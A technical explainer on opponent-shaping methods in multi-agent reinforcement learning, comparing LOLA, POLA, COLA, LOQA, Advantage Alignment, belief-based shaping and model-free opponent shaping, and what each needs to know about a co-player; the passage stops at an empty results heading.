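# Model-free opponent shaping and whether hiding a learner's parameters protects it

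## What is opponent shaping, and what could a learner hide?

Opponent shaping is a family of techniques in multi-agent reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which several agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment. An agent that uses such a technique, called a shaper, chooses its behaviour both for its immediate reward and for its effect on what another agent, the co-player, learns. Many researchers call the co-player an "opponent" even when the two agents have interests in common, and the two words are interchangeable here.

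Suppose two agents play the same game many times. During each game, each agent follows a fixed policy, a rule for what to do in each situation, and after the game it adjusts that policy based on the rewards it collected. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) gives the practical example of autonomous cars, where a company periodically trains a new policy on data from its fleet and sends it out to the cars. Some deployed software learns on a shorter cycle. According to Cursor's *Real-time RL for Composer*, the company's coding model gets feedback from users within an hour of suggesting an edit, and Cursor trains the model on that feedback.

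In such a setting, an action brings the agent a reward now and also becomes part of the experience from which the co-player learns. An agent can therefore accept a slightly lower reward now if the co-player learns a policy that suits the agent better later. The co-player may also gain from this, or it may end up worse off than if nobody had steered it.

### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

Most experiments on opponent shaping use the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. Foerster and colleagues used the following payoffs, and *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) kept them. The agent's payoff comes first in each cell.

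| | Co-player cooperates | Co-player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| Agent defects | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

In the usual story of the prisoner's dilemma, retold in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *The Sweeping Powers of Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, the payoffs are years in prison, written as negative numbers. Defecting saves the agent one year whatever the co-player does. Two self-interested players who meet once will therefore both defect and get −2, although both would have got −1 by cooperating.

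When a game is repeated, a player can base its choice on what happened before. Foerster and colleagues let their players remember one round. They justify this with a theorem by William Press and Freeman Dyson, who proved that a player with a good one-round-memory strategy can effectively limit the whole game to one round of memory. Five probabilities of cooperating then fully describe a policy: one for the first move, and one for each possible outcome of the previous round (both cooperated, only the co-player defected, only the agent defected, both defected).

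Tit-for-tat is the best-known policy of this kind, made famous by Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments. It cooperates on the first move and then copies the co-player's last move, so its five numbers, in the order just given, are 1, 1, 0, 1, 0. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, say its merits are that it cooperates with cooperators, avoids exploitation by defectors, allows a return to cooperation after an accidental defection, and is easy to explain to a partner. If one player commits to it, the other does best by cooperating.

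That last property makes tit-for-tat useful for steering a learner. Suppose a co-player has learned to defect every time, and each game lasts twenty rounds. An agent that also defects gets −2 per round. An agent that plays tit-for-tat gets −3 in the first round and −2 in the other nineteen, an average of −2.05. Against tit-for-tat, the co-player gets an average of −1.9 per round by always defecting, but would get −1 by always cooperating. If its learning moves it towards whatever scores better, it will come to cooperate over the following games. The agent's own average will then rise to −1, a full point per round better than mutual defection, after an initial period in which it was 0.05 per round worse.

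Once the co-player cooperates regularly, the agent can also defect, collecting 0 per round while the co-player gets −3, and return to something like tit-for-tat before the co-player has learned to defect again. One of the shapers that Lu and colleagues trained did roughly this. It played tit-for-tat until the co-player was cooperative enough, then switched back and forth between defecting and a form of extortion, a strategy under which the co-player gains by cooperating but the extortioner gains more.

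Scores from different experiments are not directly comparable because the payoffs differ. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024), *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) and *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) each have their own scale.

| Payoff to the agent | Both cooperate | Only the agent cooperates | Only the agent defects | Both defect |
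|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foerster and colleagues; Lu and colleagues | −1 | −3 | 0 | −2 |
| *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* | 1 | −1 | 2 | 0 |
| Garcia Segura and colleagues | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Lee and colleagues | 3 | 0 | 5 | 1 |

The 2024 scale adds 2 to every entry of the original, which leaves the incentives unchanged. The two later scales also change the proportions. Garcia Segura and colleagues make mutual cooperation worth two points more than mutual defection, compared with one point more in Foerster and colleagues' scale. Lee and colleagues also use a two-point difference, and they double what a player gains by defecting against a cooperator. Because the scales differ, an average of 1 per round means full cooperation on the 2024 scale but full defection on the two later ones.

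### Naive learners

A naive learner improves its own reward and treats the co-player as a fixed part of the environment. Its update is

θ₁(new) = θ₁ + δ · ∇₁V₁(θ₁, θ₂)

Here θ₁ stands for the learner's policy parameters, the numbers that determine how it acts in each situation, and θ₂ for the co-player's. V₁ is the total reward the learner can expect when the two policies interact, with later rewards counting for somewhat less. The gradient ∇₁V₁ has one entry for each of the learner's parameters, giving the rate at which V₁ changes as that parameter rises. The learner's new parameters are its old ones plus this gradient times the step size δ, which sets how far the learner moves. Researchers call the learner naive because the formula holds θ₂ constant, although the co-player is usually updating its own parameters at the same moment.

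In small games a program can calculate the gradient exactly, but only if it has both players' policies. In larger games the learner estimates the gradient from the actions and rewards of games it has played. In the tournament that Lee and colleagues ran, the naive learner in the prisoner's dilemma received its co-player's policy after every match, so it had more information about some shapers than they had about it.

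Two naive learners usually end in mutual defection. Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, work out why for players that respond only to the other's last move. Let cooperating cost a player c and give the other player b. The payoffs −1, −3, 0, −2 are this game with b = 2 and c = 1, after subtracting 2 from everything. Suppose the co-player cooperates with probability p after the learner has cooperated and with probability q after it has defected, and call the difference r = p − q the co-player's reciprocity. If the learner cooperates in a share x of all rounds, then in the long run the co-player cooperates in a share q + rx. The learner's average payoff is

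b(q + rx) − cx

so each unit of extra cooperation changes it by br − c. Cooperating more pays only when r is greater than c/b, which is 1/2 here.

Tit-for-tat has a reciprocity of 1, so a naive learner that faces it moves towards cooperation. Against a co-player that always defects or always cooperates, reciprocity is 0 and the learner moves towards defection. Reciprocity must be above 1/2 for the learner to move towards cooperation, and if p and q are drawn uniformly at random, only one draw in eight meets that condition. Two learners that start at random therefore tend to push each other towards defection. This is also hard to reverse. As the co-player cooperates less often, the learner's probability of answering cooperation with cooperation has less effect on its reward, so the gradient for that parameter shrinks towards zero.

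This matches the experiments by Foerster and colleagues, in which pairs of naive learners averaged −1.98 per round across 50 runs, almost exactly the value of constant mutual defection. Cooperative equilibria exist in the repeated game, but *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* describes them as "notoriously hard to converge to" for agents that each maximise their own reward.

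This is a strong tendency, but it has exceptions. Wolfe and Plotkin simulated a population of 2,500 gradient learners, each of which played all the others. With one shared step size, the population went to constant defection. With step sizes spread between 0.01 and 0.39, it went to a forgiving version of tit-for-tat, because the slow learners kept their reciprocity while the fast ones were losing theirs. An isolated pair did not escape constant defection, even with noise in its updates. Still, the result makes it plausible that a learner's step size, which nobody sees in play, can substantially affect where learning ends up.

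### Matching pennies and the Coin Game

In matching pennies, each player shows heads or tails. One player wins a point from the other if the coins match and loses a point to the other if they differ, so no shaper can make both players better off. In the only equilibrium, both players choose heads or tails at random with equal probability. The co-player can exploit any bias toward one side. In the runs by Foerster and colleagues, naive learners ended up with nearly deterministic policies, and their rewards swung widely.

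Lerer and Peysakhovich devised the Coin Game as a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperation takes more than one move. A red and a blue player move around a small grid (five squares by five in the original, three by three in the experiments by Lu and colleagues) on which red and blue coins appear. Picking up any coin earns a point, but taking a coin of the other player's colour costs that player two points. If both players pick up every coin they can, they average zero, and both do better if each takes only its own colour. The policy in this game is a neural network, and nobody can write down its expected reward as a formula.

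### Five things a learner could hide

A learner that might meet a shaper has five things it could try to keep from it.

1. Its current parameters: the five probabilities in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, or the weights of its network in the Coin Game.
2. Its learning rule, including the step size. This is the procedure that turns experience into new parameters.
3. Its rewards, that is, what each outcome is worth to it.
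4. Its actions.
5. The chance to practise against it, or against a copy of it, before the encounter that counts.

Lee and colleagues sort the methods in their tournament into similar categories, and the methods use quite different combinations of them. One method, Reciprocator, plays 2,048 unscored practice matches before every update in the matrix games. Practice can also come long before deployment. The Cooperative AI Foundation notes that the method of Lu and colleagues needs many training episodes, which is a serious problem in a field like driving, where a bad episode can kill someone.

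The five are not equally easy to hide, and revealing some helps reveal others. Actions are the hardest to hide. In the prisoner's dilemma the four payoffs are all different, so an agent can tell what its co-player did from its own reward. In the Coin Game both players can see each other on the board. Visible actions then reveal much of the policy. Counting how often a co-player cooperates after each of the four outcomes soon gives a fair estimate of its probabilities, provided its policy does not change too fast. Network weights are easier to hide. Foerster and colleagues point out that a network's internal units can be rearranged without changing its behaviour, so observed play can never identify the exact weights, though it can still be used to build a model that behaves in much the same way.

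### The argument for concealment

The case for secrecy starts from what a shaper has to work out. If the co-player is a naive learner with step size η, its next parameters will be

θ₂(new) = θ₂ + η · ∇₂V₂(θ₁, θ₂)

The shaper controls θ₁. To steer the co-player, it must work out how changing θ₁ would change the co-player's updated parameters, then choose the change that leads to the most useful θ₂. "Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness" (LOLA), by Foerster and colleagues, introduced the first shaping method, which works this way. The calculation requires the co-player's parameters θ₂, its reward function V₂, its step size η, and the knowledge that it follows only this update rule. Lu and colleagues observe that most earlier shaping methods assume such white-box access, in which the shaper can read the co-player's learning algorithm and rewards directly. Without that access, the shaper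 cannot calculate the derivative this way.

A shaper could guess the missing inputs, but a wrong guess can make it teach the opposite of what it intends. Suppose a shaper assumes that its co-player has the standard payoffs, for which the threshold of reciprocity is 1/2, and adopts a reciprocity of 0.6 to teach it to cooperate. If the co-player actually gives up 0.8 of the benefit it confers by cooperating, the threshold is 0.8, and the same behaviour teaches it to defect. A wrong guess about the step size makes the shaper switch from teaching to exploiting too early, or keep teaching long after it needed to. Both kinds of error can build up when the shaper plans over many updates. Replacing the guesses with a model fitted to play is also difficult. The Cooperative AI Foundation says that learning a differentiable model of an opponent from interaction alone may often be computationally infeasible.

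This kind of secrecy also seems easy to maintain. A player can take part in any of these games without disclosing its parameters, learning rule or rewards, and Foerster and colleagues note that an opponent's parameters are typically obscured in adversarial settings. If hiding this information prevents shaping, a learner that keeps all three private is safe by default.

The argument holds for any shaper that works by calculating the co-player's next update. Its weak point is the assumption that every shaper must work this way. An agent that learns by trial and error which behaviour makes its co-players more useful to it would not need to be given θ₂, V₂ or η, though it would need something to observe and co-players to practise with.

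## What did the first shaping methods need to know about the opponent?

A naive learner improves V₁(θ₁, θ₂), its expected reward against the co-player's current policy. A LOLA agent improves its expected reward against the policy that the co-player will have after its next update:

V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂)

Foerster and colleagues assume that the co-player is a naive learner, so this update is a single gradient step on the co-player's own reward:

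Δθ₂ = η · ∇₂V₂(θ₁, θ₂)

The step depends on θ₁, because the shaper's policy determines which changes pay off for the co-player.

To improve the objective, the shaper has to differentiate it with respect to θ₁. Foerster and colleagues treat Δθ₂ as small and approximate the objective by V₁(θ₁, θ₂) + Δθ₂ · ∇₂V₁(θ₁, θ₂), which is the reward now plus the change that the co-player's step will bring. The derivative has three terms:

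∇₁V₁ + (∇₁∇₂V₁) · Δθ₂ + (∇₁Δθ₂) · ∇₂V₁

The first term is the naive gradient. The second accounts for the co-player's change of policy but treats that change as fixed. The third, the shaping term, multiplies the effect of θ₁ on the co-player's step by the effect of a change in that step on the shaper's return. Since Δθ₂ = η∇₂V₂, the first factor equals η∇₁∇₂V₂, a matrix of second derivatives with one entry for each pair of shaper and co-player parameters.

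Foerster and colleagues left out the second term to concentrate on the third. Letcher, Foerster and colleagues (2018) restored the second term in *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games*. In *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Zhao, Grosse and colleagues (2022) skipped the approximation and differentiated the original objective directly, which they found gave better and more consistent results.

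All these versions need θ₂, V₂, η and the co-player's update rule, the inputs named in the case for secrecy. The shaper has to read θ₂ because it evaluates every derivative at the co-player's current parameters. It has to read or assume V₂, and it assumes the step size η and the update rule. Willi, Letcher and colleagues (2022) call η the look-ahead rate in *COLA* because it is the learning rate the shaper assumes, which may differ from the real one.

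In games like the Coin Game, where nobody can write V₁ or V₂ as a formula, a LOLA agent estimates the derivatives from games it has played. The estimate of ∇₁∇₂V₂ combines the co-player's rewards with how the probability of each player's actions changes with that player's parameters. So even without a formula, the agent still uses the co-player's rewards and parameters.

### A worked example

Matching pennies is small enough to do this by hand. Let the shaper be the player who wins when the coins match, and let it show heads with probability p while the co-player shows heads with probability q. Its expected reward per round is

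V₁ = (2p − 1)(2q − 1)

and the co-player's is V₂ = −V₁. Suppose p = 0.8 and q = 0.6. The naive gradient in p is 2(2q − 1) = +0.4. The co-player shows heads a little too often, so a naive learner would show heads more often as well.

The co-player is learning too. Its gradient step is Δq = −2η(2p − 1), which takes it towards tails, and the more the shaper favours heads, the larger the step. Putting q + Δq in place of q gives the objective

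(2p − 1)(2q − 1) − 4η(2p − 1)²

whose derivative in p is 2(2q − 1) − 16η(2p − 1). The three terms come out as follows for two values of the co-player's step size.

| Term | η = 0.1 | η = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| Naive gradient | +0.400 | +0.400 |
| Co-player's step, taken as given | −0.480 | −0.096 |
| Shaping term | −0.480 | −0.096 |
| Total | −0.560 | +0.208 |

Against the faster learner, the shaper should show heads less often, because the co-player is about to swing to tails. Against the slower one, it can go on exploiting the bias for a while. The sign changes at η ≈ 0.042. (The original LOLA rule, which omits the middle row, gives −0.08 and +0.304, so the signs are the same.)

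Now suppose the co-player's true step size is 0.1, the shaper guesses 0.02, and the shaper's own step size is also 0.1. The shaper raises p to 0.821 and, after the co-player takes its step, loses an average of 0.036 points per round. With the right guess, it would have lowered p to 0.744 and gained 0.002. If it had not moved, it would have lost 0.024, so a hidden step size can make shaping worse than doing nothing.

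The protection may not last, however. If the shaper sees the co-player's share of heads fall from 0.6 to 0.48 after one update, and knows that the co-player follows the gradient rule, it can solve Δq = −2η(2p − 1) for η and get 0.1. A few hundred rounds before and after the update would be enough to detect a shift that large. LOLA instead treats η as a fixed setting that the experimenter chooses.

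### What LOLA achieved with full access

With access to each other's true parameters and exact derivatives, pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.06 per round in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, close to the −1 of full cooperation, and most of them learned tit-for-tat. When a LOLA agent played a naive learner, the LOLA agent averaged −1.28 and the naive learner −1.54. Both did much better than two naive learners playing each other, but the LOLA agent gained more.

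Estimates of second derivatives from sampled games are noisy. When pairs of LOLA agents had to estimate the derivatives this way, they averaged −1.17, and the standard deviation across runs rose from 0.19 to 0.34.

### Replacing the parameters with a model

For a co-player whose parameters are hidden, Foerster and colleagues proposed a substitute. The shaper watches the co-player, records each situation s and the action u that it took there, and picks the parameters under which those actions were most likely:

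θ̂₂ = the value of θ₂ that maximises Σ log π(u | s; θ₂)

Here π(u | s; θ₂) is the probability that a policy with parameters θ₂ chooses u in situation s. The shaper estimates θ₂ by maximum likelihood, which means finding the parameters θ̂₂ that make the co-player's observed actions most probable. For the five-number policies of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, it counts how often the co-player cooperated after each outcome. For a neural network, it trains a second network to predict the co-player's actions. The shaper then uses θ̂₂ wherever the LOLA formula has θ₂. Because the co-player keeps changing, Foerster and colleagues repeatedly refitted the model to the most recent play.

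Foerster and colleagues tested this in the Coin Game with pairs of LOLA agents, in ten training runs. Agents that read each other's true parameters took coins of their own colour about 80% of the time, while agents that had to model each other did so about 60% of the time. Naive learners took coins indiscriminately, so about half were their own colour. Compared with that baseline, modelling the opponent gave roughly a third of the improvement that full access gave. The researchers attribute the shortfall to errors in the fitted parameters, which add noise and bias to the gradient.

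These percentages are limited evidence. Zhao and colleagues found bugs in the original Coin Game program, including one that settled every tie in favour of the red player, and report that these bugs make the original results irreproducible. Both players in the test were also shapers that could benefit from cooperating, so the experiment did not measure how well a shaper with a model can steer a naive learner, or one trying to be hard to model.

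A LOLA agent with a fitted opponent model no longer needs access to θ₂, but it still uses the co-player's rewards and a guess at η, and it still assumes that the co-player takes a plain gradient step. The rewards are easy to supply in the standard test games because the games are symmetric, so the co-player's payoffs are the shaper's own with the roles swapped. Swapping the roles would not give the right rewards for a co-player with unusual preferences.

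### The same behaviour with different parameters

Fitted models have a further problem, which Zhao and colleagues were the first to identify. Two sets of parameters can produce exactly the same behaviour and still lead LOLA to different updates.

In the matching-pennies example, suppose the co-player's program stores φ = 2q instead of q. The co-player behaves the same, but a gradient step of size η on φ moves q only a quarter as far as a step of size η on q. With η = 0.1, this changes the shaper's gradient from −0.56 to +0.16. A shaper that has learned q perfectly from observation still cannot tell which gradient is right, because that depends on how the co-player's program represents q.

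Zhao and colleagues tested the effect in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. They gave each agent an exact model of the other's behaviour, as if it had unlimited data, and varied only the form of the model. When the model was an ordinary table of five numbers, LOLA agents learned to cooperate with probability 1.00 after mutual cooperation. When the table mixed those numbers together in a reversible way, the probability was 0.23, and the agents also rarely cooperated on the first move.

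Their remedy, proximal LOLA (POLA), measures every policy change by its effect on behaviour. The shaper looks for a policy that maximises its reward after the co-player's update, minus a penalty for how far the new policy's action probabilities lie from the old ones. It assumes that the co-player updates in the same way. The ideal calculation doesn't depend on the parameters, so the shaper can use any model that reproduces the co-player's behaviour. With the mixed table, POLA agents still cooperated with probability 1.00 after mutual cooperation.

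The results with POLA considerably weaken the case for hiding parameters. When the agents could remember the whole game, POLA agents that fitted models of their opponents behaved much like those that read their opponents' parameters. In the Coin Game, with the bugs removed, the agents with fitted models cooperated only slightly less. LOLA agents in the same version of the game soon learned to defect every time, even though they could read each other's parameters.

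The models needed a lot of data, though. Each agent observed 200 batches of 2,000 games between sets of updates. The shaper also used the co-player's actual rewards to train an estimate of its future rewards, and simulated further games with a perfect copy of the environment's rules. POLA removes the dependence on parameters partly by assumption. Its forecast is the same for a gradient learner that stores φ as for one that stores q, even though the first learns more slowly.

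### Looking further ahead, and meeting another shaper

LOLA looks only one update ahead, so it can't weigh a long period of teaching against the rewards that follow. A shaper can simulate more updates, but each one builds on the last, so it has to calculate them in sequence and keep them all in memory to differentiate through them. Zhao and colleagues simulated only two to four co-player steps in their larger experiments, partly because more steps would have meant fewer games per batch. The model-free method of Lu and colleagues avoids differentiating through these updates.

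The assumption of a naive co-player also fails when the co-player is another shaper. Letcher and colleagues illustrate the consequences with a tandem bicycle whose riders face in opposite directions. They pedal with forces x and y, and each tries to minimise a cost:

(x + y)² − 2x for the first rider, and (x + y)² − 2y for the second

The squared term increases both players' losses when they work against each other, and the other term makes it easier to pedal forwards. Two naive learners that start with x = y settle at x = y = 0.5, where each has a loss of 0. Two LOLA agents with a step size of 0.1 settle at x = y = 0.67, where each has a loss of 0.44. Each LOLA agent increases its own value because it predicts that the other will reduce its value in response. Letcher and colleagues call this "arrogant" behaviour and prove that LOLA can only converge to outcomes that are worse for both players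 in this game.

Letcher and colleagues' own method, stable opponent shaping (SOS), adjusts the strength of the shaping term. SOS scales the term down when it points against the rest of the gradient, or when the players are close to a point where both their gradients are zero. Letcher and colleagues prove that with small enough steps, SOS converges to stable points of this kind if it starts near them. It still learned tit-for-tat in the prisoner's dilemma about as well as LOLA. SOS forecasts the co-player in the same way as LOLA, so it needs all the information that LOLA needs.

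Another response is to model the other shaper, as a second-order LOLA agent does by assuming that its co-player is an ordinary LOLA agent. Foerster and colleagues found no advantage in this. Against an ordinary LOLA agent, the second-order agent averaged −1.17, compared with −1.04 for a first-order agent. Against a naive learner, it averaged −1.46, compared with −1.28 for the first-order agent, because it wrongly assumed that the learner was using LOLA.

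COLA (consistent LOLA) addresses the regress this starts, in which each agent models the other's model of it. Willi and colleagues train two neural networks, one per player, to map both players' parameters to an update, until each network's update is the best gradient step given the other's. The method requires the co-player's payoffs, parameters and gradients, and assumes that the co-player will use the matching rule. COLA agents reached a near-optimal total payoff in the prisoner's dilemma but did not learn tit-for-tat. Willi and colleagues also proved that consistency does not fix LOLA's failure to stay at stable points, although earlier work had suggested that inconsistency was the cause.

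### Forecasting behaviour from rewards

The methods so far predict how the co-player's parameters will move. *LOQA* (Aghajohari, Duque and colleagues, 2024) instead predicts the co-player's behaviour from its rewards. It assumes that the co-player chooses action b in situation s with probability proportional to exp(Q₂(s, b)), where Q₂(s, b) is the total reward the co-player can expect if it takes b and then plays on. Under this assumption, the co-player cooperates half the time when cooperating and defecting have equal values, and 73% of the time when cooperating is worth one point more.

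The shaper can change those values. If it defects after the co-player defects, it makes defecting worth less to the co-player, which directly lowers the co-player's probability of defecting under the assumed rule. The calculation uses the co-player's rewards and its value function, or an estimate of that function, but needs no step size, policy parameters or second derivatives.

LOQA needed much less computation than POLA. Aghajohari and colleagues trained their agents on the three-by-three Coin Game in two hours, compared with eight for POLA. Two LOQA agents playing each other averaged 0.3 points per move, while two agents that always cooperate get 0.35. On grids up to six by six, every LOQA run met the strictest standard for cooperating with other LOQA agents while resisting an opponent that always defects. No run of POLA or of Lu and colleagues' method met it on any grid larger than three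 by three. Aghajohari and colleagues acknowledge that LOQA is limited by its assumption about the opponent's behaviour, because it cannot shape an opponent that does not choose actions by their estimated value.

Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, reduce the idea to a small correction of ordinary reinforcement learning. An action's advantage is the amount by which its expected total reward exceeds the average for that situation. A standard learner makes an action more likely in proportion to its own advantage A₁. Advantage Alignment replaces A₁ at time t with

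A₁(t) + βγ · S(t) · A₂(t)

where A₂ is the co-player's advantage, S(t) is a sum of the shaper's own earlier advantages in which recent ones count for more, γ is the discount on later rewards, and β sets the strength of the correction. If the game has gone well for the shaper, S(t) is positive and actions that help the co-player become more likely. If it has gone badly, they become less likely. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) chose the method for training language models because it had performed well in complex scenarios and its computation scales well. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma it produced a policy close to tit-for-tat.

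Duque and colleagues also prove that, under a condition on how the policies are parameterised, LOLA can be written as an update of this general type, containing products of the two players' advantages. LOQA's shaping term differs from theirs only by a scaling factor. So this family of methods requires the co-player's rewards, which are needed to calculate A₂, but does not have to use its parameters.

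In one experiment, Duque and colleagues used a negotiation game in which two agents divide items. Each agent usually knows only what the items are worth to itself, but they made the values public because access to the co-player's value function would otherwise have given their shaper an unfair advantage over ordinary learners. They did not test the method with the values hidden. The method also needs more information as the number of players grows. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (Duque, Ciuca and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a simulated economy with several companies and investors, using a formula that adds a term for the advantage of every other player.

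The methods use all of this access during training. The tests of LOQA and Advantage Alignment against other agents used policies that no longer learned and responded only to what they observed in the game. The results show that these policies cooperate and resist exploitation, but not that the shaper can steer an unfamiliar learner whose rewards it has never seen.

### Shaping beliefs

*Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (Sane, Sivachandran and Paleja, 2026) applies the same mathematics to an opponent's beliefs instead of its learning. It studies games such as Avalon, in which some players are secretly spies and the others try to work out who they are. The shaper tries to influence what each observer believes about the shaper's own role.

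The method assumes that observers revise their beliefs by Bayes' rule. Suppose an observer thinks the shaper is equally likely to be a spy or an ally, and the shaper does something that a spy would do 20% of the time and an ally 60% of the time. The observer then lowers its probability that the shaper is a spy from 50% to 25%. The shaper simulates several such revisions, estimates how valuable the resulting beliefs are to it, and differentiates that estimate back through the revisions to its own policy.

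Sane and colleagues prove a general formula for any opponent whose behaviour depends on an internal state that changes by a differentiable rule. The formula gives LOLA when the state is the opponent's policy parameters and the rule is a gradient step, and it gives their own method when the state is a belief and the rule is Bayes'. With their method, the shaper needs the list of possible roles, an estimate of what each observer can see, and a reasonable model of how observers draw conclusions, but not the opponent's parameters, step size or rewards. Errors in the model of observers add up over the simulated belief updates.

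In Avalon, the shaper won 34% of games with ordinary reinforcement learning and 56% with the method when it modelled each observer's view separately. In Rescue-the-General, a game played on a map, its win rate rose from 10% to about 20% with three simulated revisions, though with a large standard error, and fell to 7% with five. Sane and colleagues trained the shaper alongside the opponents it faced in these tests and left open whether its skill would transfer to other opponents.

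The table lists what each method uses beyond the opponent's visible actions.

| Method | Opponent's parameters | Opponent's rewards | Assumption about the opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOLA | Read, or fitted to its actions | Needed | Takes one gradient step of known size |
| SOS | Read | Needed | Takes one gradient step of known size |
| COLA | Read | Needed | Shapes in return, by the matching rule |
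| POLA | Read, or fitted to its actions | Needed | Improves its reward while limiting changes in its behaviour |
| LOQA | Not needed | Needed | Favours actions with higher expected reward, by a fixed formula |
| Advantage Alignment | Not needed | Needed | Favours actions with higher expected reward, and learns to increase it |
| Belief-based shaping | Not needed | Not needed | Revises beliefs roughly by Bayes' rule and acts on them |

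## How does model-free opponent shaping work, and what did it still observe?

In Model-Free Opponent Shaping (M-FOS), the method of Lu and colleagues, an agent practises repeatedly against a learner, and a general-purpose optimiser strengthens whatever behaviour brought the agent the most reward over the whole encounter. Unlike LOLA and its successors, M-FOS does not rely on a formula for how the co-player will act or change.

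### The meta-game

M-FOS treats playing and learning as parts of one larger game, the meta-game. Each move in the meta-game is a whole episode of the ordinary game, after which the co-player learns. A series of episodes makes up a trial, and M-FOS itself learns only at the end of a trial. In Lu and colleagues' matrix games, a trial lasts 100 episodes, so the co-player updates its policy about 100 times.

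| | Repeated prisoner's dilemma | Meta-game |
|---|---|---|
| State | The outcome of the last round | Both players' policies in the last episode |
| Action | Cooperate or defect | A complete policy for the next episode |
| Reward | The payoff from one round | The shaper's total payoff from one episode |
| Observation | The whole state | All or part of the state, depending on the experiment |
| What changes the state | Both players' moves | The shaper's choice and the co-player's learning rule |

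The shaper chooses its next policy with a meta-policy, a neural network with its own parameters ψ. In the matrix games, this network takes in ten probabilities, five from each player's policy, and passes them through a layer of 256 units. It returns a distribution from which the shaper draws its next five probabilities. The shaper can therefore change its policy completely between episodes, for example from tit-for-tat to constant defection, while a naive learner can change its policy by only one gradient step.

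### The training loop

The algorithm has two nested loops, one for the episodes within a trial and one for the trials.

1. Give the meta-policy random parameters ψ.
2. Begin a trial by giving both players random starting policies.
3. Reset the game and play an episode with the current policies.
4. Let the co-player update its policy by its own learning rule.
5. Feed the meta-policy its observation and take the shaper's next policy from its output.
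6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until the trial ends.
7. Adjust ψ to increase the shaper's total reward over a trial, and go back to step 2.

The parameters ψ stay the same throughout a trial, but the shaper's behaviour can change between episodes because the meta-policy receives a new observation for each one.

The co-player's learning rule appears only in step 4, where the program runs it. M-FOS can train without being given the rule, as long as it can practice against a learner that follows it.

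In the matrix games, Lu and colleagues calculated each player's expected reward exactly instead of sampling rounds, so M-FOS trained on rewards with no sampling noise. The naive learner it trained against had a fixed step size of 1 in the prisoner's dilemma and 0.1 in matching pennies.

### Why total reward is enough

A shaper might play a trial of ten episodes against a co-player that begins by always defecting. If the shaper also defects throughout, it averages −2 per round in every episode, and the ten averages add up to −20. If it plays tit-for-tat, it averages −2.05 per round while the co-player defects and −1 once the co-player cooperates. If the co-player defects for three episodes before switching, the ten averages add up to −13.15.

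An agent that optimized each episode separately would choose a reward of −2 over −2.05 and keep defecting. M-FOS optimizes total reward over the trial, so it learns to play tit-for-tat without needing a model of why the co-player changed.

The same thing can be seen in the mathematics. Let s be the state before episode t, a the policy that the shaper chooses for it, and R the shaper's reward in it, each with the subscript t. The probability of a particular trial is a long product. It contains the probability π(aₜ | sₜ; ψ) of each choice by the meta-policy, and the probability of each change that the co-player's learning then produces. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum. The terms for the co-player's learning do not contain ψ, so they vanish when M-FOS differentiates with respect to ψ. The gradient of the expected total reward is then the average, over many trials, of

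Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ; ψ) · (Rₜ + Rₜ₊₁ + … + R_T)

This is the ordinary policy gradient of reinforcement learning, applied to the meta-game. It makes each choice more likely in proportion to the reward the shaper collected from that episode onwards. The co-player's learning affects the gradient through those later rewards, but the shaper doesn't have to differentiate the co-player's learning step. LOLA's shaping term does contain that derivative.

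Lu and colleagues used two optimisers for step 7. The first, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), is a policy-gradient algorithm that limits how much a single update can change a network's behaviour. Their version discounted rewards by 1% per episode, so a reward 50 episodes away still counted for about 60% of its value, whereas LOLA looks one update ahead. The second, a genetic algorithm, uses no gradients. It scores a population of 2,048 networks by the reward they earn, keeps the best one, and makes new candidates by adding random noise to the parameters.

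This reasoning requires the co-player's learning rule to stay the same, as *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* states. The co-player is then a fixed part of the meta-game, even though its policy keeps changing, and the shaper faces an ordinary single-agent problem.

The same work finds a flaw in how M-FOS applies the policy gradient when a co-player learns from a batch of games played in parallel. An action fully affects the reward in its own game but contributes only a small part of the data behind the co-player's update. That update then affects every game in the next batch. M-FOS gives the current episode too much weight compared with later ones, which weakens the signal it needs for shaping and makes its training less efficient.

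### Training against another shaper

When two M-FOS agents train together, the co-player's learning rule is no longer fixed, because each agent's meta-policy changes between trials. The agents avoid the infinite regress that LOLA runs into, since neither differentiates through the other. But Lu and colleagues point out that the two agents are now independent learners in the meta-game, and that the outcome of independent learning depends heavily on the learners' starting points.

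Lu and colleagues therefore control the starting point. At first, each M-FOS agent plays only naive learners. The probability of facing a naive learner then falls gradually from 1 to 0, and the other M-FOS agent is the opponent the rest of the time. The change is slow enough for both agents to keep playing nearly optimally against the current mix of opponents. The idea comes from a game-theory procedure for choosing among equilibria, in which all players start with the same expectation of how a rational player behaves and repeatedly adjust to one another.

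With this schedule, pairs of M-FOS agents averaged −1.01 in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, almost full cooperation, and mostly played tit-for-tat.

Lee and colleagues later reproduced this result and showed how much it depends on the training schedule. They scaled self-play scores so that the worst method in their tournament got 0 and the best got 1. In the prisoner's dilemma, M-FOS agents trained only against naive learners scored 0.005 with each other, while those trained with the schedule, tested outside the tournament, scored 1.028. The schedule was less reliable in the Coin Game, where only one of three training runs with the original code passed their check.

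### Results in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

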